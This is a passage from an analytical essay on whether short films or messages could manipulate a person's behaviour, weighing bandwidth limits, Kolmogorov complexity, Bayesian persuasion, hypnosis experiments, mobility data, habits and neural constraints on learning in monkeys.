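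| Where we count the input | Bits per second | Viewing time to match 80 years of deliberate action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | 11 seconds |
| Optic nerve, strongly stimulated | 100 million | 3 minutes |
| Optic nerve, natural scenes | 10 million | 28 minutes |
| High-definition video file | 5 million | 56 minutes |
| Optic nerve, lower estimate | 1 million | 4.7 hours |
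| Layer IV of the primary visual cortex | 10,000 | 29 days of 16 hours |
| What a person can deliberately use | 10 | 80 years |

The sceptic's argument is much stronger for text than for video. A ten-word message, at 140 bits, carries only as much information as 14 seconds of deliberate action. If the message has to make sense, it carries about 50 bits, which is equivalent to five seconds of action. Ana could therefore do far more things this afternoon than anyone could say to her in ten words.

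### How much the viewer can use

The last row of the table is the most useful for the sceptic. Zheng and Meister's figure applies to perception as well as action, because the card champion and the speedcuber were taking in information at that rate. Zheng and Meister argue that someone watching a streamed film never extracts more than about 10 bits per second from it.

If a film can affect Ana only through deliberate perception, it can reliably select among only about as many courses of action as she could have carried out while watching it. A ten-minute film would give 6,000 bits of control, or 30,000 at 50 bits per second. Specifying a four-hour evening takes 144,000 bits, so in either case the film could not reliably select most possible evenings. These figures give some support to the sceptic's other argument, that vision influences behaviour through a narrow stage of recognition.

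The weak point is the assumption that all input passes through deliberate perception. The experiments measured how much information people could use while trying to do a task with a right answer. They didn't measure how much a film might change someone's mood, or whether some strange pattern could affect the brain by another route. Zheng and Meister consider whether the many images people don't notice might leave a detailed mark on the brain. They think this is possible in principle but know of no convincing account of how it would happen.

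In their best-documented example, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which partly reorganised the kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. The range shrank by a factor of 4.5, so even a brain that adapted perfectly would have gained only about two bits of information. Physically changing a brain can therefore give very little control over it. But this was one experiment on ordinary visual development, and nobody was searching for images that would do more.

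So the sceptic's premise is false for deliberate action sequences if we count every possible video of reasonable length as an input. But if a short film has to determine a much longer stretch of behaviour, there are probably more action sequences than inputs a person can respond to differently. Whether this is true depends on how the brain handles images, so we can't establish it from bandwidth alone.

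### Counting policies

The sceptic arrived at the premise by comparing people to programmable computers, and for computers it is easy to prove. A machine that receives three bits and answers yes or no has eight possible inputs. A program for it must give an answer to each one, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible programs, and a three-bit input cannot select among them all.

This holds for any number of inputs. If Ana could see any of N films and has two possible responses to each, she has 2^N policies for responding to films, and 2^N is always larger than N. A better screen widens the gap, because each new film is another situation the policy must cover. On this reading, the sceptic was right to infer the premise from the fact that people are programmable, and didn't need to measure the eye.

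The size of the gap depends on how many situations we include. Suppose n yes-or-no facts describe Ana's situation, such as whether it is raining and whether the bus has come. There are then 2^n possible situations. If her response to each takes 10 bits to specify, about the information in one second of deliberate action, her whole policy takes 10 × 2^n bits.

With 20 facts, this is about 10 million bits, or two seconds of the same video. Each additional fact doubles the length, so with 40 facts the video would last about 25 days, and with 100 it would last about 8 × 10^16 years, several million times the age of the universe.

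A hundred facts is not many. If Ana takes in 10 bits per second, ten seconds of experience could be any of 2^100 different sequences, and a policy for responding to the last ten seconds would need an entry for each one. Watching video for every waking second of her 80 years would give her enough bits to specify a policy covering 49 facts. Counting the full 10^9 bits per second that reach her senses would raise that to 57.

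But a person could not follow most of these policies. A policy that gives an unrelated response to each of 2^100 situations would have to be stored somewhere, and Zheng and Meister put the upper limit on what the connections in a human brain can store at about 5 × 10^14 bits. That is equivalent to about three years of continuous video, which leaves room for far more policies than there are possible films of ordinary length. But they think this limit is a huge overestimate. They estimate that genes and a lifetime's learning together supply at most about 5 gigabytes, the size of a video a little over two hours long. The policies that people could acquire in the ordinary way may therefore not outnumber possible long feature films. The premise is certainly true for policies in a programmer's sense, where any table of responses counts, but it is less certain for policies that a person could have.

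### Which one a manipulator needs

For most of the harm a manipulator might do, the number of possible inputs should be compared with the number of possible action sequences rather than policies. A fraudster who persuades Ana to transfer her savings on Tuesday morning needs her to do it only once, in circumstances he can largely foresee. He has no reason to care what she would have done if it had snowed, and he doesn't even need to determine her whole sequence of actions.

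Policies matter when the manipulator can't foresee the circumstances. Suppose he can show Ana one film on Monday and wants her at a particular bank on Tuesday. The bus might be late, the street might be closed, or her sister might call. Ten such uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, make 1,024 possible situations. Specifying a separate 10-bit response for each would take 10,240 bits, which is about two thousandths of a second of video. The film can easily hold that many bits, but he still has to find one that works.

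If he wants to control her for a year with that one film, he faces far more than a hundred uncertainties and cannot specify a separate response for every combination. Accepting a wider range of responses would barely help. If half of all possible responses suited him in every situation, he would need one bit per situation instead of ten. Even with only a hundred uncertainties, that is still 2^100 bits, far more than a film can hold.

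He gains much more by ignoring situations that don't matter to him. If he cares about only 1,000 of the 2^100 and can identify them beforehand, he again needs only 10,000 bits. The counting objection is therefore strongest against someone who wants to dictate an unrelated response to every possible event after a single exposure.

Ngo's attackers need their victims to keep spreading the infection in situations that no one planned for, but the responses they want are related, because all of them serve the same end. Someone who sends Ana to the bank on an ordinary errand wants this kind of policy too. They tell her where to go and leave her to deal with the late bus.

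## Can a short message select a long course of action by naming a goal?

A possible reply to the counting objection is that a message can produce a long course of action without describing it, as long as it names a goal and the person works out the steps. For example, someone can send Ana to the bank without planning her journey.

A jukebox works in much the same way. Choosing one of 128 records takes seven bits, but a three-minute song at CD quality contains about 250 million. A *decoder* is whatever turns a short input into a long output. Here it is the jukebox, and in Ana's case it is her brain, with its knowledge and skills. The seven bits are a *pointer*, a short input that picks out something complex the decoder already contains. The jukebox can still play only the 128 songs loaded into it.

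### The shortest input that works

*Conditional Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest input that makes a given decoder produce a given output. The formal definition uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In *On Empirical Entropy* (2011), K(x|y) is the length in bits of the shortest input that makes this machine output x when it is also given y. The machine gets y "for free" (*Algorithmic information theory*, 2008), so y doesn't add to the length. For example, let x be the text of a novel and y a disc of 1,000 novels that includes it. K(x|y) is then about ten bits, plus the length of a short routine for looking up the novel. If the disc were blank, the input would have to contain the whole novel in compressed form.

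Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, begin with a simpler version that applies to any decoder D:

L(x) = the length of the shortest y for which D(y) = x

This length depends heavily on D. The choice matters less among universal machines, because switching between them changes the complexity of any output by at most a fixed amount. A difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters if the output is a million bits long, but it would be far larger than a 20-bit message. People also differ in what they know. "Castle on the queen's side" is a complete instruction to a chess player but meaningless to someone who has never seen the game.

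Grünwald and Vitányi also point out that if a source can send only two messages, each one conveys at most one bit, however complex the messages are. Ana and her sister could write two long plans for looking after their mother and agree that one telephone ring starts the first plan and two rings start the second. The number of rings determines which plan they follow, but not what either plan contains.

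The pigeonhole principle still applies. In this version of the theory, no program can be the beginning of another, which lets the machine detect where each one ends. At most 2^n outputs can therefore have a program of n bits or fewer. As Grünwald and Vitányi note, "one billion" is a short name for a large number, but most numbers of about that size take a dozen words or more because they have no pattern that allows a shorter name.

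### Eight hours from 20 bits

Suppose Ana knows a million goals that someone might ask her to pursue on a free Saturday. Choosing one of them takes 20 bits. English carries about one bit per character, so a request of around 20 characters, such as "Paint the spare room", should be enough.

If Ana then works for eight hours at 10 bits per second, her actions contain about 288,000 bits, or 14,400 times as many as the request. Most of the difference comes from her knowledge of painting. She knows to empty the room, cover the floor, fill the cracks and paint the ceiling before the walls. Other details depend on the room, such as where the cracks are, or on events during the day, such as the paint running out.

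The sender chooses none of this. Choosing the colour from a chart of 32 would take another five bits, and every further detail would take more. Dictating all eight hours, including the choices that neither Ana's habits nor the room would determine, could take up to the full 288,000 bits.

The counting limit still applies. There are 2^288,000 possible action sequences of that length, so for one drawn at random, the chance that some 20-bit message produces it is at most 1 in 2^287,980. Anyone who relies on goals to answer the counting objection has to accept this figure, but they claim that a short message can name most of the outcomes people care about.

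### Destinations and directions

Naming a goal helps even more when a manipulator needs a policy, because one goal covers situations that nobody foresaw. AI researchers often express a goal as a *reward function*, a rule that scores each situation or action. They usually choose the rewards and let a system learn how to earn them. In inverse reinforcement learning, they instead observe behaviour and try to infer the rewards behind it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studied this problem. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell as calling the reward function, not the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

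A goal can take fewer bits to state than a policy. Suppose Ana's town has 1,024 junctions, each with four roads leading out. Naming the junction by the bank as the destination takes ten bits. A policy that gives a direction at every junction takes two bits per junction, or 2,048 in total. If a street closes, somebody has to rewrite part of the policy, but the destination stays the same. A cyclist could also use the destination, but the directions might send her the wrong way up a one-way street.

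"Be at the bank by noon" applies in all 2^100 combinations of a hundred yes-or-no facts, provided that Ana can work out what to do in whichever one she meets. No film could hold a separate response for each combination, but she doesn't need to store a table of responses or even to have thought about most of the situations. A message can therefore select a policy whose full table of responses is much longer than the message. It still can't select every possible policy. The ten bits that name a junction distinguish only 1,024 policies out of 2^2,048, and most of the others would lead Ana round town in loops.

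*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that there are tasks no *Markov* reward function can capture, meaning one that scores each step without regard to what happened earlier. Suppose we want Ana to take the same road to work every day, but we don't mind whether it's the north road or the south road. A Markov reward would have to score the two roads equally on Monday and equally on Tuesday, so going north on Monday and south on Tuesday would score as well as taking the same road both days. But a manipulator isn't restricted to this kind of scoring, and can tell Ana to pick a road and stick to it.

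Human psychology is a bigger obstacle. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives two reasons why inferring rewards from behaviour is difficult. Several reward functions usually fit the same policy, and the real relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is very complex. The ambiguity wouldn't hinder a manipulator, since any goal that leads to the intended behaviour will do. The complexity is more of a problem, because Ana could sincerely decide to paint the spare room and still not do it.

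### Pressing "go"

A short message that names a goal can have enormous effects without containing any more bits. benwr's LessWrong post *biological humans collectively exert at most 400 gigabits/s* prompted a discussion of this. benwr reasoned that an agent making one binary choice per second can at best halve the range of possible worlds each second, keeping the half it prefers. By this reasoning, 8 billion people with at most 50 bits per second each would have at most 400 billion bits per second of control over the world. A commenter asked why anyone should find this small, since it means choosing among 2^400,000,000,000 possibilities every second.

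Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, raised a more serious objection. Suppose a program starts up a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and gives it the objective of maximising utility according to whoever pressed the "go" button. Pressing the button is one binary choice, but the world may then become almost exactly what you wanted, which is much better than just landing in the better half of the possibilities. benwr added a note to the post accepting that its opening claim was "not quite right".

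Soares's example shows that a single choice can bring about a result that suits the chooser extremely well, but the choice is still between only two results. Ana can press the button to make the world go her way, but she can't use it to make the world go Ben's way or to get a third result that neither of them wants. If she was equally likely to press it or leave it alone, pressing it is one bit of optimisation. The result fits her wishes so closely because someone designed the machine to find out what they are, so the details come from Ana herself rather than from the button press. According to a comment in the same thread, people are already "kind of 'lucky'" by this measure, since a finite amount of information can start an agent that goes on acting for them without limit.

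Commenters had a similar exchange about Wentworth's theorem that bits of optimisation can't increase with distance. One imagined sending a few lines of code to a remote server, where they start a superintelligence that optimises the whole world. This would count as only a small amount of optimisation, because the probability of producing those lines by typing at random isn't terribly small by the theorem's standards. Another commenter agreed but added that the sender hasn't chosen the superintelligence's goal and needs more bits to do that. Another 20 bits would be enough to choose among a million goals.

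Ana already has aims of her own, which is a difficulty for a manipulator. The message "do whatever you like today" might start eight hours of energetic activity, but he would not control what she did. To use her intelligence, he has to supply the goal as well as the signal to begin.

In the "Trojan Sky" thread, the commenter whose reading Ngo endorsed described how an attack could do this with very little data. The sky loads the smallest possible "mesa-optimizer" (an optimiser produced by another optimiser) into the victim. The commenter noted that hackers have fitted working programs into very few bytes. On this reading, that program is just an interest in glitchers, which leads the victim to study their moans and gestures. The moans and gestures are a second program, which mostly fails to run on human brains. Once the victim understands what they were supposed to mean, the full program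 can run on him.

So the short input gets the victim to build a decoder for a longer one. He still has to receive the later instructions, which come from the glitchers rather than from the original flash of light. Ngo wrote that he thought of the attack as inefficient because it is inherently difficult to overwrite someone's thinking with only a brief image.

### Outcomes with short names

Most of the outcomes that people fear from manipulation have short names, which people use when they describe their fears. "She gives her savings to a cult" has 31 characters, or about 31 bits. It covers a vast number of action sequences, since she could give the money by cheque or bank transfer, happily or in tears, and the cult would get it in every case.

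Some outcomes take more information to specify. A random 12-character password drawn from the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard takes about 79 bits, and the order of a shuffled pack of cards takes about 226. A manipulator could still fit either into a short paragraph. A paragraph could not specify eight hours of movements with no pattern, but it is hard to think why anyone would want them.

The person also has to know what the name refers to. "Reconcile the accounts" is enough for a bookkeeper, but if Ana has never kept books, the message also has to explain how to do it. A 300-page textbook has about 600,000 characters, or about 600,000 bits at about one bit per character, which would take her nearly 17 hours to absorb at 10 bits per second. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, the textbook is part of y for the bookkeeper, so it adds no bits to the message, but for Ana it is part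 of the input.

Understanding a goal doesn't guarantee the ability to achieve it. Ana knows what "win the world chess title" means, but that doesn't enable her to win it. Short requests also leave a lot to the listener's interpretation. A nurse and a gangster might respond very differently to "Take care of my brother." A manipulator who relies on such a request has to know how the particular listener will interpret it.

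### Naming a goal and getting someone to adopt it

Ana also understands "give your savings to a stranger", but she doesn't do it. A universal Turing machine runs whatever program it receives, but a person who hears a goal usually learns only what somebody else wants. This is why Bryan Caplan can be so confident about his ten words. Two or three of them are enough to name the act, and he doesn't think the rest could make him do it.

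The relevant length is therefore that of the shortest input that gets Ana to pursue the goal. That input may be much longer than the goal's name, or it may not exist. If a stranger can name a million goals but Ana would take up only eight of them at his request, his requests give him three bits of control over her instead of 20.

Sometimes the best input doesn't name the goal. Ana might ignore "Paint the spare room" but get out her brushes on reading "Your mother is coming to stay on Saturday". The second message is 41 characters long, about twice the length of the first. It works because she already wants her mother to think well of her, so changing what she believes is enough.

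Kamenica (2019) says you can change people's behaviour by giving them incentives, making an action easier, or providing information, and he reserves the word "persuasion" for the last. Economists have studied how much a sender can achieve with information alone when the listener reasons perfectly.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent and acquits otherwise. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but he must report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the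 investigation.

Without any investigation, the judge acquits everybody. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Suppose that, out of 100 defendants, it reports "guilty" for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 defendants has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts them all. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

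No investigation could get more than 60 convictions out of 100. If a listener updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, her average belief after the evidence must equal her belief before it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this *Bayes plausibility*, and they show that it is the only limit on the beliefs a sender can produce in a rational listener. The judge's average belief in guilt must stay at 30 per cent, and she convicts only when her belief is at least 50 per cent. If she convicted 70 per cent of defendants, her average belief would be at least 35 per cent, which is too high. In general, if the listener starts with a probability p and acts only at a probability of t or more, the sender succeeds at most a fraction p/t of the time.

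The prosecutor needs only one bit per case to reach 60 per cent, and a longer message would not raise that figure. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender can do just as well using only messages that recommend an action, as long as the listener always finds it in her interest to follow the recommendation. So the sender never needs more messages than this kind of listener has actions to choose from.

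The same calculation puts a low limit on telephone fraud, at least against a perfectly rational target. Suppose one in a hundred callers who claim to be from Ana's bank really are, and she will move her savings only if she is at least 90 per cent sure the caller is genuine. She will then move them on at most one in 90 of these calls, counting the genuine ones, however long or cleverly the callers talk.

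Real fraud often succeeds because its victims are wrong about where the evidence comes from. Ana may assume that only her bank could know about her last three payments. If a fraudster has bought a list of them, she will be far more certain than she should be, and the limit no longer protects her. The model also treats her preferences as fixed, so it would not cover an input that changed what she wants, like the sky in Ngo's story.

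### Half a message per project

Bandwidth does matter if the sender has very little of it for each decision. Le Treust and Tomala (2019), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, consider a sender who must persuade someone about many separate matters over a limited channel. Their example is a firm that wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. The investors gain 1 from approving a good project and lose 7 from approving a bad one, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good.

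With one yes-or-no message per project, the firm can get 4/7 of its projects approved, by the same formula as the prosecutor's (1/2 divided by 7/8). If the investors allow only one message for every two projects, the firm does better to send one message about each pair than to discuss half its projects and ignore the rest. It sends "good" whenever both projects in a pair are good, one time in six when only one is, and never when both are bad. After a "good" message, each project in the pair has a 7/8 chance of being good, so the investors approve both.

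| What the firm does | Share of projects approved |
| --- | --- |
| One message for each project | 57% |
| Half as many messages, ignoring half the projects | 29% |
| Half as many messages, one for each pair | 33% |
| Half as many messages, combining very large batches | approaches 52% |

The last figure comes from Le Treust and Tomala's main theorem. Say that a message m arrives with probability λ_m and changes the listener's belief from μ to ν_m. H is the *entropy* of a belief, its uncertainty in bits, and c is the channel's capacity, the number of bits it can reliably carry for each decision. The sender can do no better than the best set of beliefs that satisfies two conditions:

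Σ λ_m ν_m = μ

H(μ) − Σ λ_m H(ν_m) ≤ c

The top line is Bayes plausibility, and the bottom line requires that the messages remove no more uncertainty on average than the channel can carry. By combining enough decisions, the sender can get as close to this limit as they like. Only the channel's capacity matters, not whether noise or a small number of messages limits it.

The firm loses only about five percentage points when the number of messages is halved. By the same formula, it could get the full 57 per cent with about 0.69 bits per project, and more bandwidth would not help it. The prosecutor needs even less, about 0.28 bits per case over a long run of cases. A ten-word message can carry 140 bits, so a rational judge's reasoning limits how far she can be persuaded, and the size of the message hardly matters.

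As the capacity for each decision approaches zero, though, the sender does hardly any better than by staying silent. If a manipulator had to use one ten-word message to influence a million unrelated decisions, he would have about 0.00014 bits for each. The shortage of inputs would protect someone in this case, but only because the decisions are unrelated. When a person adopts a goal, thousands of their decisions depend on it.

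### Snakes, acid and hypnosis

Hypnosis has a reputation for making people adopt a goal without persuasion, so that they perform an act once the hypnotist names it. In a 1939 experiment, Rowland asked four hypnotised people to pick up a rattlesnake, and three tried. He asked two hypnotised people to throw concentrated acid at an assistant, and both did. When he asked 42 unhypnotised people to pick up the snake, all but one refused to go near it. Young got similar results in 1952, when seven of his eight hypnotised subjects did as he suggested.

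Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney with better comparison groups. They asked students to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with a bare hand, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. An invisible sheet of glass protected the students from the snake. The experimenters washed each student's hand immediately after it touched the acid, and secretly swapped the acid for a harmless coloured liquid before the throw.

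One group of six was deeply hypnotised. Another six couldn't be hypnotised, and Evans told them to fool the hypnotist by pretending. The hypnotist, Orne, didn't know who was in which group, so he put the same pressure on both. Other groups knew they were awake and had no reason to pretend. Orne acted as though he expected some of these groups to comply and others to refuse.

| Group | What the experimenter's manner suggested | What they did |
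| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hypnotised students | Compliance | 5 carried out all three acts |
| 6 students pretending to be hypnotised | Compliance | All 6 attempted all three |
| 6 students awake | Compliance | 5 attempted both acid tasks, though 2 of them refused to handle the snake |
| 6 students awake | Refusal | 3 tried to pick up the snake, and 1 attempted both acid tasks |
| University colleagues, informally | Refusal | None would even take the coin out of the acid |

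(The sixth hypnotised student became upset at the sight of a harmless lizard, so the experimenters stopped.)

Hypnosis was not necessary for any of these acts. Almost all the students who tried them said afterwards that they had felt safe, because they believed responsible scientists wouldn't let anyone get hurt in an experiment. Some supposed that the snake had no venom left, or that the assistant would duck. One thought the assistant was an illusion done with mirrors. So the students hadn't adopted the goal of injuring the assistant, even though they did what someone with that goal would do.

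The groups were small, and Orne and Evans thought statistical tests would be inappropriate. They also stressed that their results don't settle whether hypnosis can make people do things they believe are truly harmful. They doubted any experiment could settle it, because people will always assume the experimenter has taken precautions.

The experiment does show how much a short request can achieve when the listener already has a suitable goal, in this case being a good experimental subject. Orne and Evans wrote that the experimenter could "virtually predetermine" what people would do by subtly conveying whether he expected them to comply. In earlier informal experiments, Orne had given people a stack of pages of random digits and told them to add up the rows, tear each finished page into at least 32 pieces and go on to the next. The experimenters tired of watching before the participants stopped.

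A manipulator couldn't get the same results just by copying the instructions. When Orne and Evans's colleagues faced the same snake and acid, they refused, however hard they were pressed. They weren't taking part in a formal experiment, and their relationship with the experimenters was different. The students already trusted the people giving the instructions, so the instructions could be short.

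## Does it help a manipulator that human behaviour is repetitive and constrained?

A request as short as "Paint the spare room" works because Ana already knows how to paint. People spend much of their time doing things they have done before, which suggests another reply to the counting objection. If everything people actually do is a small part of what is physically possible, a manipulator only has to choose within that part, and the number of actions outside it doesn't matter.

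Behaviour is *low-dimensional* if a few variables account for most of its variation. For instance, when Ana closes her hand, her fingers bend together, so you can estimate the angle of every joint from a single number, how far the hand has closed.

Researchers usually find such variables by *principal component analysis*. They look for the combination of measurements that varies most from one observation to the next, then for the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the total *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If two components account for 80 per cent of the variance, a plot of the data with those components as its two axes loses only the other 20 per cent.

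Low-dimensional behaviour can still include a great many actions. A tuning dial has one dimension, but if it has a million distinguishable settings, choosing one takes 20 bits. Low-dimensional behaviour can also be unpredictable. A coin toss involves a single variable, and nobody can predict it. Conversely, a pianist playing from memory moves her fingers in a very complicated way, but anyone who knows the piece can predict the next note.

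### Shaping a hand round imaginary objects

Santello, Flanders and Soechting (1998), in *Postural Hand Synergies for Tool Use*, asked people to shape the right hand as if to grasp and use familiar objects, and measured 15 joint angles in the fingers and thumb. The objects were imaginary because a real one pushes the fingers into place, as *Neural bases of hand synergies* explains, and the researchers wanted to see the shape the brain had planned. Across 57 objects, two components accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variance in these angles. West and Hogan (2025), in *Kinematic hand synergies differ between reach and grasp and functional object manipulation*, report that other researchers have found similar results in sign language and piano playing, though most studies cover simple grasping.

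The figure depends on the task and on whose hands you measure. In *Quantitative Investigation of Hand Grasp Functionality*, which varied the position, shape and size of the objects, two components explained about 79 per cent of the variance and four explained 93 per cent. In an earlier analysis by the same researchers that pooled everybody's data, two components explained less than 65 per cent. One person's hand may therefore be simpler to describe than hands in general, which would help a manipulator who studies a single target.

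But the leftover variance is not random. Santello and colleagues found that even the small components beyond the third carried further information about which object the person had in mind. Suppose each of the two main components has 100 distinguishable settings, which gives 10,000 hand shapes, or about 13 bits. If each of the other 13 components has only two settings, very close together, they add very little variance but another 13 bits, which roughly doubles the information and raises the total to about 82 million shapes.

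Variance also measures the size of a movement rather than its consequences. For example, the "confirm" and "cancel" buttons in a banking app may be a centimetre apart.

### Where 45,000 phone users were

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song and colleagues, 2010) used three months of mobile-phone billing records to measure how predictable people's movements are. The researchers chose 50,000 anonymous users who called fairly often and visited more than two places. The records listed the nearest phone mast for each call, and each mast served an area of about 3 square kilometres on average. They gave no location for about 70 per cent of a typical user's hours, so the researchers estimated what complete records would have shown. They also dropped the 5,000 users with the most gaps.

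If a typical user had moved at random among the places they visited, the uncertainty about their location each hour would have been 6 bits, equivalent to a choice among 64 equally likely places. Once Song and colleagues accounted for how often people went to each place, and in what order, the uncertainty fell to 0.8 bits, less than that of a choice between two equally likely places.

They converted this into a limit on prediction with a formula known as Fano's inequality:

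S = H(P) + (1 − P) log₂(N − 1)

S is the uncertainty in bits, N is the number of places, and P is the largest share of guesses that any method could get right. H(P) is the uncertainty about whether a guess is right. The last term covers wrong guesses, when the person could be in any of the other N − 1 places. With S = 0.8 and N = 64, P is about 93 per cent, and most users had a limit close to this. No user had a limit below 80 per cent, including those who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres.

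The 93 per cent is an upper limit, and Song and colleagues did not try to reach it. Simply guessing that people are in the place they most often are at that hour of the week would have been right about 70 per cent of the time.

This helps a manipulator who wants to know where Ana will be when his message arrives. If she is always at work at eleven on a Tuesday, he has fewer situations to plan for. But her home, her bank and her sister's house could all lie within the same 3 square kilometres, and the records don't show what anyone did there. The predictions are also weakest for unfamiliar places, and a manipulator may well want Ana to go somewhere she has never been. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, which used much more precise tracking of over 400 people, found that key limits on accuracy include visits to new places and to places people visit only once.

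Predicting Ana is also different from steering her. If you already know a typical user's past movements, learning everything they saw and heard in the next ordinary hour, including advertisements, phone calls and the weather, could remove at most the remaining 0.8 bits of uncertainty about where they went. This is some comfort, but only about ordinary hours. Office staff may be in very predictable places all morning, but a fire alarm will still send them to the car park within minutes.

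### Actions that start by themselves

People follow routines in what they do as well as in where they are. For *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia, six times a day for a week, what they were doing. The participants also rated how far habit had prompted the action, how far habit helped them carry it out, and whether they intended to do it. Habit had prompted 65 per cent of the actions and helped people carry out 88 per cent, and 76 per cent matched the person's intentions.

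At least 41 per cent of the actions must have been both prompted by habit and intended, since 65 and 76 add up to 41 more than 100. By the same arithmetic, in at least 23 per cent of cases something other than habit prompted the action and habit then helped the person carry it out. Those cases would be convenient for a manipulator, who would only need to get the person started.

But people may not be good judges of their own habits. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) compared people's explanations of their behaviour with what predicted it, in an online experiment on helping and a study of students' coffee drinking. Participants underestimated the influence of habit and overestimated that of inner states such as mood. If the participants in Rebar and colleagues' study did the same, the true share of habitual actions could be higher than 65 per cent.

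Habits give a manipulator ready-made links between inputs and actions. If Ana picks up her phone whenever it buzzes, anyone who can make it buzz can make her pick it up. But the manipulator can use only the habits she already has, and can't expect the buzz to make her do something else.

### Choosing among likely days

The phone records allow a rough estimate of how much regularity helps. With 64 places and 24 hours, Ana has 64^24, or 2^144, possible schedules for a day. If her location carries only 0.8 bits an hour, nearly all her actual days will follow one of about 2^19 (half a million) schedules. A ten-word message carries 140 bits, slightly too few to give every possible schedule its own message but far more than enough for every likely one.

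The sceptic therefore shouldn't count every physically possible action when a manipulator only wants Ana to have one ordinary day rather than another. Having enough messages still doesn't guarantee that one of them would work.

A manipulator confined to ordinary behaviour could still do harm, because harmful acts often consist of ordinary ones. Ana pays her rent by tapping a few buttons on her phone. She would pay a fraudster with almost the same taps, and only the account number would be unusual.

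### Cursors that monkeys could not learn to move

The sceptic can use the same evidence. If something about the brain keeps behaviour within a small region, it may also stop anyone from pushing behaviour outside that region. Experiments with *brain-computer interfaces*, which use signals from electrodes in the brain to control a device, have tested this for neural activity in monkeys.

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, recorded from 85 to 91 electrodes in the primary motor cortex, an area that controls movement, in two rhesus monkeys. A computer turned the activity into the motion of a cursor, which the monkeys had to move from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. The activity of neurons that share connections tends to rise and fall together or in opposition, so the recorded activity did not vary freely. Its main patterns fit in a space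 of about ten dimensions, which the researchers called the *intrinsic manifold*.

Once a monkey was controlling the cursor well, the researchers changed the rule that linked its neurons to the cursor. In a simplified example, two neurons always fire faster or more slowly together, and the cursor goes right when they fire faster. One new rule might send the cursor left when they fire faster, and the monkey can adapt by using its existing patterns for new purposes. Another rule might send the cursor right only when one neuron fires faster and the other fires more slowly, which requires a pattern that the monkey's neurons don't normally produce.

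In 42 sessions, Sadtler and colleagues tested a new rule that used existing patterns, and the monkeys regained good control. In another 54 sessions the rule required new patterns, and control mostly stayed poor despite hundreds of attempts per session. The researchers made sure that both kinds of rule disrupted control equally at first and required similar changes in individual neurons. When they brought back the original rule at the end, monkeys that had been using existing patterns briefly did worse because they had to undo what they had learned. The monkeys had no such setback after a rule that required new patterns, which suggests they had learned little or nothing.

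Oby and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, tested whether monkeys could change the order of their neural activity patterns. If the activity normally passed from pattern A through B to C, the monkeys could not make it go from C through B to A. They also could not break the natural sequences in the other ways the researchers asked for. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the team work, the monkeys failed even though they could see the required pattern on a screen and would be rewarded for producing it.

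These experiments are good evidence that a brain's wiring makes some activity very hard to produce, even when the animal has good reason to try. They are weaker evidence that such activity is impossible. Sadtler and colleagues limited their conclusion to "the timescale of hours" and thought that several days of practice might help. In *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, a commentary on the later experiment, Orsborn (2025) likewise writes that the sequences "cannot change rapidly", and compares them to the plateau that people reach when practising a tennis serve.

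### From monkeys' neurons to human eyes and ears

An unusual act need not involve unusual neural activity. The monkeys were trying to reach the same eight targets throughout, and the difficulty came from a hidden rule that no natural task would impose. Ana can give away her savings using patterns her motor cortex produces every day. The constraint would matter more for movements unlike any she has made, and perhaps for thoughts unlike any she has had. In a news release, NICHD, the US health institute that helped fund the 2014 work, reports that the researchers speculated similarly about people thinking "outside the box".

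The monkeys also had to find the new patterns themselves, whereas a sight or sound acts on the brain from outside and might cause activity that nobody could produce at will. Researchers triggered activity of this kind in rats when they caused seizures, but they did it by sending light straight into the brain. An image has to work through the visual system. If it affects behaviour only after the brain has recognised what it shows, as the sceptic suggested, it may never cause anything so abnormal. Neither monkey experiment tested this, because neither tried to force the missing patterns with pictures or sounds.

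It is also not clear how low-dimensional brain activity is. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* points out that most experiments use simple tasks, which could by itself make the activity look simple. A monkey moving a cursor to eight targets, for example, doesn't need many patterns of activity. Large recordings in mice, however, show high-dimensional activity. Carandini and Harris helped to develop a mathematical model in which both descriptions are correct. On a spiral staircase, one number, how far you have climbed, fixes your position, but the staircase takes up three dimensions. In the same way, a few hidden variables could drive activity that spreads across many dimensions.

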